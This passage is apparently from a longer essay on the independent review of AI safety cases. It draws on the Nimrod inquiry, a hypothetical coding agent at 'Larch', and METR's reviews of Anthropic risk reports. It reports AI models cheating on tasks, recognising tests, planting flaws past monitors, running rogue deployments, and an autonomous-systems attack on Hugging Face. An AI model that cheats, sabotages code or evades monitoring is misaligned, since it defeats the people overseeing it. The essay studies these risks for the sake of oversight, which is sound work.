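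A procedure for closing findings, like Larch's, achieves nothing if the reviewer doesn't look for any. QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed person to the most important handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions at any of the meetings, and then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports. BAE Systems had misled QinetiQ, but the reports contained the open and unclassified hazards, so anyone who read them would have had a good chance of noticing.

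The ministry did little better. Its team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed the safety adviser who was supposed to audit the case. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes the pressure on the team when the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave it more to do. A 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet had already warned of low staffing and declining experience, but officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

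(BAE Systems responded to the inquiry that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, and QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.)

A reviewer who only read the reports would have missed some faults. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the regulator that Britain set up after the inquiry, lists false claims in the safety case. One was that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire broke out, which had no such system. Another was that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, when hot air routinely ran through it during flight. Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected the second claim, but almost nobody at its home base knew that the safety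 case existed.

### Why the author and the checker need different qualifications

Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), repeated twelve faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Several concern review. Auditors tended to check how the authors had produced the document instead of whether it was right. The authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe, so they usually reached the conclusion they started with. They also left out the crews and mechanics, who knew the aircraft best.

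A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticism from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. He thought this might be partly because they lacked the skill.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services and their regulator stop outsourcing safety cases to industry and write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. This recommendation is about who writes safety cases, and it is compatible with using outside reviewers. The people who write a safety case should know how the system works in daily use and have to live with the consequences, and their reviewers should not depend on them. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) also called for thorough independence in regulation and auditing.

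His recommendation did blur the two jobs in one respect, because he wanted the regulator to own each safety case, and a regulator is badly placed to judge its own document. Under current British rules, an aircraft's operator owns the safety case while the aircraft is in service, somebody independent checks it, and the Military Aviation Authority then reviews it.

"In-house" also needs some care when applied to AI, because Haddon-Cave wanted the people who used the aircraft to write the safety case instead of the manufacturer. Larch both makes and uses its coding agent, so its own staff, including some of the engineers who approve the agent's changes, should write the safety case. Those engineers would know, for instance, if their colleagues had begun to approve changes without reading them. A developer that sells its model to hospitals knows much less about how people use it, and would need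 hospital staff to help write the parts about use.

### The skills a review team needs

Tim Kelly, whose four-step method Larch's reviewers used, warned that safety cases need people who can build an argument and people who can criticise one, and that companies often overlook the second skill. Criticising a safety case for an AI system takes at least five kinds of knowledge.

| Skill | A question about Larch that requires it | A short test |
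|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Which hazards are missing from Larch's list? | List hazards from the system description alone, then compare them with an experienced team's list |
| Model evaluation | Did Larch get the agent's best performance? | Read ten transcripts and pick out the runs that failed because of a refusal or a broken tool |
| The threat | How would a saboteur hide a flaw that Larch's tests would not cover? | Hide a flaw in sample code and see whether the monitor catches it |
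| Security | Do the permission settings really close every other route to live code? | Find the one open route in an altered copy of the settings |
| Statistics | How much do 300 runs of 30 tasks prove? | Explain why repeated runs of one task count for less than runs of different tasks |

The third skill depends on the model. Someone who knows how to sabotage software can do little to review a claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon. One person may have two or three of these skills, and a small team can borrow a statistician for a day. But the team should say in its report which skills it lacked, because readers will otherwise assume that it checked everything equally well.

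The engineers who use the agent want to keep using it, so they should not join the review team, but the reviewers should interview them. An hour spent interviewing a Nimrod crew would have exposed the error about the hot pipe.

### Testing reviewers with a practice case

Degrees and job titles are weak evidence of whether someone can find faults in an argument. Larch's board could test this by giving candidates a practice safety case with planted faults, along with a folder of logs, settings and test records. The planted faults could be modelled on those in the Nimrod's safety case.

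| Fault in the Nimrod's safety case | Similar fault in the practice case | Where a candidate could find it |
|---|---|---|
| It relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist | The monitor supposedly reads every change, but it skips one folder | The monitor's settings |
| It described the hot pipe as in use only during engine start | The agent supposedly runs only in office hours | Server logs |
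| It overlooked gaps in the pipe's insulation | The monitor is supposedly always on, but it was down for two days | Incident records |
| It put fuel leaks at one per million flying hours, although there had been about 30 a year in 1988 | Engineers supposedly almost never approve a flawed change | Records of flaws found later |
| It missed that overflowing fuel could run back into the compartment with the hot pipe | The case treats two tools separately, although the agent could use one to reconfigure the other | The system description |

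A candidate who reads only the safety case will miss the first four of these faults, however well they reason. The practice case should also contain faults of reasoning, such as a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence.

Five faults are too few for a reliable result. Suppose a strong reviewer finds each fault with a probability of 70% and a weak one with a probability of 30%. If the pass mark is three out of five, the weak reviewer passes about 16% of the time and the strong one fails just as often. With 15 faults and a pass mark of eight, both error rates fall to about 5%. (This assumes that the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one does not help with the others.)

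Candidates could pass the test by objecting to everything, so it should include a few sound passages that look suspicious, and markers should also count wrong objections. Candidates should give a reason for each finding. They should be free to use the AI tools they would use in a real review, as long as they can explain their findings without them.

The test results also help in choosing reviewers who find different faults. If the best candidate finds 9 of the 15 faults and a second finds 8, 7 of which the first also found, the pair would find 10. A third candidate might find only 6 and fail the test, but if the first found just 2 of those, that pair would find 13. The third candidate would then be the better partner for the first.

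Larch's engineering managers should not write or mark the test, because they could make it easy for reviewers they like. An industry-wide body could do both better, since it could keep a stock of practice cases secret and compare candidates across companies.

### What existing rules require

Existing rules mostly require expertise without saying how to demonstrate it. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, requires the company behind a project to have competent experts prepare its report. The public authority that examines the report must have, or have access to, sufficient expertise. The directive does not define "competent" or "sufficient".

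The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment is a standing body that reviews environmental assessments at the request of the authority making the decision. For each project, it assembles a separate group of experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject and their lack of any stake in the project, and it publishes its advice. This arrangement would suit AI well, because a permanent staff could keep the method consistent while different specialists reviewed different risks.

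The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about evaluators' qualifications. It says outside evaluators should know the risk in question, have experience of testing models and be able to protect confidential information. For teams that test models, it suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to search hard. Because the code's standard is for testing models, a person could also meet it without having examined a safety argument.

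None of these rules requires a reviewer to show that they can find a fault.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

QinetiQ was an adviser to the Ministry of Defence, not BAE Systems. But the ministry's own team was responsible for the last phase of the safety case, so QinetiQ was partly checking the work of its biggest customer. The ministry provided about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition, and kept a 19% stake after selling the rest of the company, according to The Register (2007).

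It is unclear whether this dependence affected what QinetiQ did. QinetiQ had not read the report, so it cannot have suppressed the contents, and the inquiry's summary calls QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". But a reviewer that gets more than half its income from one customer has a strong reason to be compliant.

Repeat business gives a reviewing firm more to lose from a harsh verdict than the fee for one review. If a developer pays a firm $200,000 for each of three reviews a year, and the firm expects the arrangement to last five years, it has $3 million at stake at the outset. Even honest reviewers may then be more willing to accept a weak explanation.

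Larch could reduce the pressure in several ways without waiting for a law:

- The board picks the reviewers, and the engineering department has no veto.
- Larch pays the full fee before the review starts, whatever the verdict turns out to be.
- The contract specifies the work, because a fixed fee otherwise rewards a reviewer who reads less. Payment by the day has the opposite problem, and Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases padded out to justify invoices.
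- No firm reviews Larch's safety cases for more than three years in a row.

The board also needs at least one member who can understand the review. Haddon-Cave advises organisations that outsource work to remain an "intelligent customer", which the ministry was not.

Money is only one source of pressure on reviewers. The Military Aviation Authority lets operators decide who checks their safety cases, provided that the checker is not unduly influenced by "commercial, peer or rank / status pressures". An employee from another part of the organisation can qualify. At Larch, an engineer who reports to the head of engineering could not qualify, even if their pay did not depend on the result.

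People also move between developers and the organisations that assess them. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to criticise it, and one who used to work there may have to judge an argument they helped to write. Such overlaps are common because the field is small. SaferAI, for example, graded a safety framework that it had helped to write.

QinetiQ's signature implied a check that had never happened. Larch's contract could prevent this by requiring the reviewers to sign a statement like this one:

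> We read the safety case and the hazard analysis in full, and 50 of the 197 transcripts. We did not read the monitor's code. Nobody on the team has expertise in payment systems. One of us worked for Larch until 2024 and took no part in the verdict. Larch provided 8% of our firm's income last year.

A lazy reviewer could still sign it falsely, but telling a specific lie about a specific document would be much riskier for them than giving a vague approval.

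### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a profession of AI reviewers. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

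Since audits differ in how much confidence they justify, the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | How much the auditors can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | A starting point for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice |
| 2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
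| 3 | They take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The label "level 1" would be more useful than the word "audited", because a reader would know not to treat the audit as protection against a dishonest developer. But the levels mainly describe what the auditors could see and how much they had to assume. A careless firm with excellent access could still do what QinetiQ did, so a level is of little use without a record of the auditors' work.

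To control the quality of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of America's listed companies. Where one organisation lacks some of the expertise needed, several could form a joint team. Auditors would also choose their own criteria. The weakness of PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook was that they just confirmed the criteria Facebook had picked.

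To protect independence, they recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be for developers to pay into a common fund, with a separate body choosing and paying the auditor. A developer could then no longer punish an auditor for a harsh verdict by hiring a different one.

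The paper has more than 40 authors, many of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems or might gain from greater demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their affiliations show how hard it is to find people who know this subject well and have no stake in it. The proposals may still be right, and authors did not have to endorse every claim.

### Are there enough reviewers?

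Neither cost nor a shortage of experts should prevent audits. If nine developers each released a major model every month, and each review took about four person-months, as the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case did, the reviews would take 432 person-months a year, or 36 people working full time. Their salaries would be a trivial expense for the developers. Six people working full time could finish one review in about three weeks, so a review that starts early need not delay a release for long.

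But those 36 people would only review arguments. Checking the product as well, or auditing a whole company at level 2, would take far more work, and nobody has good figures for how much. Each team would also need to cover all five skills. People with those skills can often earn more working for a developer, and every cooling-off period shrinks the pool of reviewers, much as stricter rules reduced the number of medical-device certifiers in Europe.

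Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality. Growing too fast could lead to the routine, box-ticking audits they want to avoid. It seems wiser to review a few high-stakes decisions properly and say openly which others nobody has reviewed.

Cheap reviews can also cost more in the end. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, over seven times the cost of the first. That figure excludes the loss of the aircraft and its crew.

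For now, many developers will have to choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and an independent person who knows less. The choice should depend on the task. If a former Larch employee points out that the monitor skips a folder, anyone can confirm it in the settings, so the employee's past hardly matters. If the same person reports finding nothing wrong, readers have to take that on trust. Larch should therefore invite conflicted experts to look for faults, and leave the verdict to reviewers who have nothing to gain from it and enough skill to understand what the experts found.

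## Reviewing with access to confidential evidence

Even a skilled, independent reviewer can judge only what the developer shares. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case worked almost entirely from published documents. By contrast, the nonprofit evaluator METR published reviews of five Anthropic risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, and for each one it had access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

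### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's first report of this kind dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It went through nine pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and made three general claims about Opus 4:

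- It is unreliable at very complex tasks.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR a full draft on August 20 with its planned cuts marked, and METR finished its review about ten weeks later. METR also read a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from the company's tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was.

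METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own view would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous capability. Another was that METR knew of every unusual technique that could make the model more capable.

In one answer, Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out, and people who monitor it rely on reading them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error came from miscommunication inside the company, which a reviewer with only the document could not have discovered.

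METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare those answers with what the employees knew. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

Interviewing one employee is a weak check on a company's answers. If 20% of the staff with relevant knowledge knew something that contradicted those answers, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them, and 15 interviews would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15). This assumes that the reviewer picks people at random and that they speak freely. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

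METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was with the second claim, which covers only complex tasks. Recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a motive, might be simple enough for Opus 4 to do without written reasoning. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would then be less informative than the company thought. The difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data depends on Anthropic's precautions, and METR also could not tell how the company had judged that difficulty.

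An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these before publication, so the published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it made four general claims: that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found no evidence of such goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests, and that limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult.

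METR received the full report on February 11, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR published a review of each version, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, which covers the original report. This is good practice because a reader who sees only the corrected version learns little about how well the developer assesses risk without help.

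METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the first of the two, agrees with the overall conclusion but gives METR's position on the third claim as "uncertain". Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them or how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of several kinds of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks. The tests might therefore have missed more serious misbehaviour too.

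The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Those five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so.

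Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some doubts and raised others. The company said that an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Anthropic also disclosed that its scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments. Staff had then checked that the unscanned environments looked no worse than the rest. That check and further scan results persuaded METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor.

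METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions to the report. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model learns from rewards, as the main possible source of bad goals, although other stages could produce them too. The other was that the report had not defined, in testable terms, the abilities a model would need for sabotage.

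The objections about test recognition and the staff survey remain in METR's second review, which has the same title as the first. A company can clarify an argument in three weeks, but answering these objections required new experiments.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

METR's next review, from May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, about the danger that AI could automate research and development and greatly speed up progress in powerful technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe this way. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

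METR now had the survey questions, which were worse than the published summary suggested. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero.

Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. A heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge people towards reassuring answers. Because of its own trials of AI tools, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

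METR also asked about the five changed answers. It saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard. But one of the five had never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" (METR, 2026). The accurate result was 15 "no" answers and one missing answer.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap, because Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an argument for using AI research as the early indicator, since a model might become dangerous in another field first.

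METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools.

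Reviews meant to inform a release cannot use evidence from public use after launch. Someone reviewing the same document before Opus 4.6 launched would not have had months of uneventful public use as evidence, and might have had to reject Anthropic's argument. METR's review of the sabotage report also relied on public use, though less heavily.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review but had not. METR later reviewed two sections.

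*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the first review "relatively lightweight" and explains that the reviewers used only the internal version of the report.

The other was part of a much larger project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

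For the same project, METR made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

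The private version of Anthropic's report was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

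The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

### Reviewing a developer's case or building a separate one

METR distinguishes these reviews, in which it starts with the developer's claims and evidence and criticises them, from "holistic" assessments. In a holistic assessment, METR decides for itself what could go wrong, gathers evidence and argues for its own view of the risk. METR (2025) announced a plan to carry out holistic assessments regularly for whole companies instead of single models.

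The first result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they used those models. METR ran its own tests, collected incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved, and had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the company's monitoring.

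METR focused on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

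Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report had included rogue deployments among its pathways, and METR had agreed that the model added little risk through them. The two findings are compatible, but they would give a reader different impressions. Anthropic assessed how much one of its models added to the risk of a catastrophe, while METR assessed what agents across four companies could already do. METR also gave little weight to artificial tests of whether models misbehave, which had been central to Anthropic's argument.

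A separate assessment can find dangers that the developer never considered, but it takes far more work and access. It also still requires trust, as METR relied on statements from the companies, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. A separate assessment also doesn't show whether the developer's own argument is sound, which a board needs to know before it signs.

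### Judging what the developer cuts

When a developer publishes a shortened version of its assessment, readers cannot tell whether the missing parts matter. Someone who has read the full text can tell them without revealing the contents. METR judged Anthropic's cuts in the pilot report on four points:

- **Scope.** What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification.** Do the reasons it gave fit what it removed?
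- **Balance.** Is the company's interest in secrecy strong enough to outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality.** Does any of METR's disagreement with the report depend on the missing text?

METR found the cuts in the pilot report small and reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It asked for a summary of one cut passage, which explained how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used for Opus 4. METR could not verify the estimate, so readers learned that the evidence existed but not whether it was correct.

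Anthropic made five cuts to the Opus 4.6 report. It attributed four to intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR accepted all five cuts, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included facts that it had shared only in private messages, so its check did not cover outright omissions.

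Larch could apply the same four tests if it published its safety case for customers.

| Difference between the full and public versions | Larch's reason | The reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The public version leaves out the monitor's instructions | Security | Justified. The results of testing the monitor are still there |
| It leaves out the price of the monitoring software | Commercial secrecy | Justified. The price has no bearing on the risk |
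| It leaves out that all three missed flaws were in login code | Security | The reason is genuine, but the conclusion depends on this. Larch should disclose that the three were of one kind, and what it did about them |
| "Probably just under 5%, possibly more" becomes "under 5%" | None, because Larch did not mark it as a cut | Restore the original wording |

The last row is why reviewers should compare the whole of both versions and not just look at the blacked-out passages.

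This method works less well when most of the evidence is secret. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. A second expert might therefore have read that evidence differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

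### What the access terms allow

Anthropic's control over METR's text varied from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, checklist answers, one interview | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, answers to questions | Redaction and a veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
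| Automated research, May 2026 | A confidential supplement, including the survey questions | Redaction and a veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and a veto | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

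Anthropic never used its veto over publication on a review that METR later published, but a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften criticism in advance. In its October 2026 update on independent evaluators, Anthropic gave up this veto over the work of six METR staff, who now get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

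A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research and Transluce each examine agreed topics in their pilots with OpenAI. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, tests, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. In the six-week pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce examines how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

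**Staff interviews.** Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Interviewing more of the approved employees does little to fix this, because the developer chose them. An employee with bad news may also keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation.

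OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters for Apollo Research, which has already worked with OpenAI to test methods for preventing scheming.

**Disputes and publication.** The protocols also provide for resolving disputes. The hardest would be over whether a damaging finding is confidential. If the developer has the last word, it can suppress the finding by redacting it, so somebody outside both organisations should read the passage and decide. The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a security hole, but it should have a fixed end date, and the assessor should be free to say that a finding has been delayed.

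### Did OpenAI keep its chief executive's promise?

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR reports that he did so after Anthropic had said it would set up such a programme, and after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

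Critics think the November agreements fall well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Employees can do both, and she thinks conversations with staff show outsiders what they are missing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment.

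OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company official said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and does not mention Altman's promise.

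The critics are right about the promise, because an employee does not need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. The limits matter more to Apollo Research than to Transluce because the two are trying to find out different things. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading the company's chat. Apollo Research has to find out whether models subvert control during everyday internal use, and the people who noticed something odd may not be on the list.

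Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If Apollo's final report finds no subversion, readers will need its explanation of those limits to tell whether it looked in the right places or OpenAI kept it from doing so.

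## Assigning people to argue against the safety case

Reviewers with full access can still miss a danger if they are told to look for something else. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers already try to build safe systems and satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so a safety specialist who sets out to show the same thing adds little. Specialists are useful, in her view, when they try to show that the system is unsafe. Leveson also thought that writing a document to argue for safety encourages confirmation bias.

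At Larch, the two instructions would lead to different questions.

| Subject | A reviewer asked to confirm that the agent is safe | A reviewer asked to find out how it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Does it read every change, as Larch states? | What could reach a live product without passing the monitor? |
| Approval by engineers | Did an engineer approve each change? | How could the agent get a tired engineer to approve a bad one? |
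| The 200-flaw test | Did the review catch 197? | Which kinds of flaw did Larch never try? |
| Withdrawing the agent | Does Larch have a procedure? | How much could the agent do before Larch finishes the procedure? |

The second reviewer needs a method, because "find something wrong" is a vague instruction. Leveson's own method, STPA, starts from the losses to avoid and works back to the actions that keep the system under control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has the analyst consider four ways in which each action could lead to harm:

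- Nobody takes it. At Larch, an engineer might mistake a planted flaw for an honest error and leave the agent running.
- Taking it causes harm. Withdrawing the agent might leave a half-finished change in a live product.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. Sixty copies might plant flaws before Larch withdraws them.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. Larch might let the agent back in before finding out why it planted the flaw.

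Larch had thought of the first, and its outside reviewers found the third. The other two are new.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good one already records the doubts about it, and Google DeepMind had found half of the doubts on its reviewers' list. But it had missed the other half, which is a good reason to have someone else look for doubts as well. A person looking for danger is also biased and may present a trivial doubt as a serious one, so a third person has to decide which doubts matter.

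### Who argues, who answers and who decides

OpenAI has proposed a procedure for its own training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it.

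Anthropic used a looser arrangement for its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. An internal stress-testing team saw evidence beyond the report, went through several rounds of revision with the authors and wrote its own review, as METR did. Anthropic says both reviewers endorsed the authors' view of the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The authors did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for agreement. They say the exercise substantially changed their threat models and supported changes in training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

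The agreement between Anthropic's two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR had read a draft of the internal one.

A regulator could also organise the opposition. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, propose that regulators commission "risk cases", which argue that a system is too dangerous, and weigh them against the developer's safety case in something like a trial. (Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, used the same term differently. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep their authors' attention on risk.)

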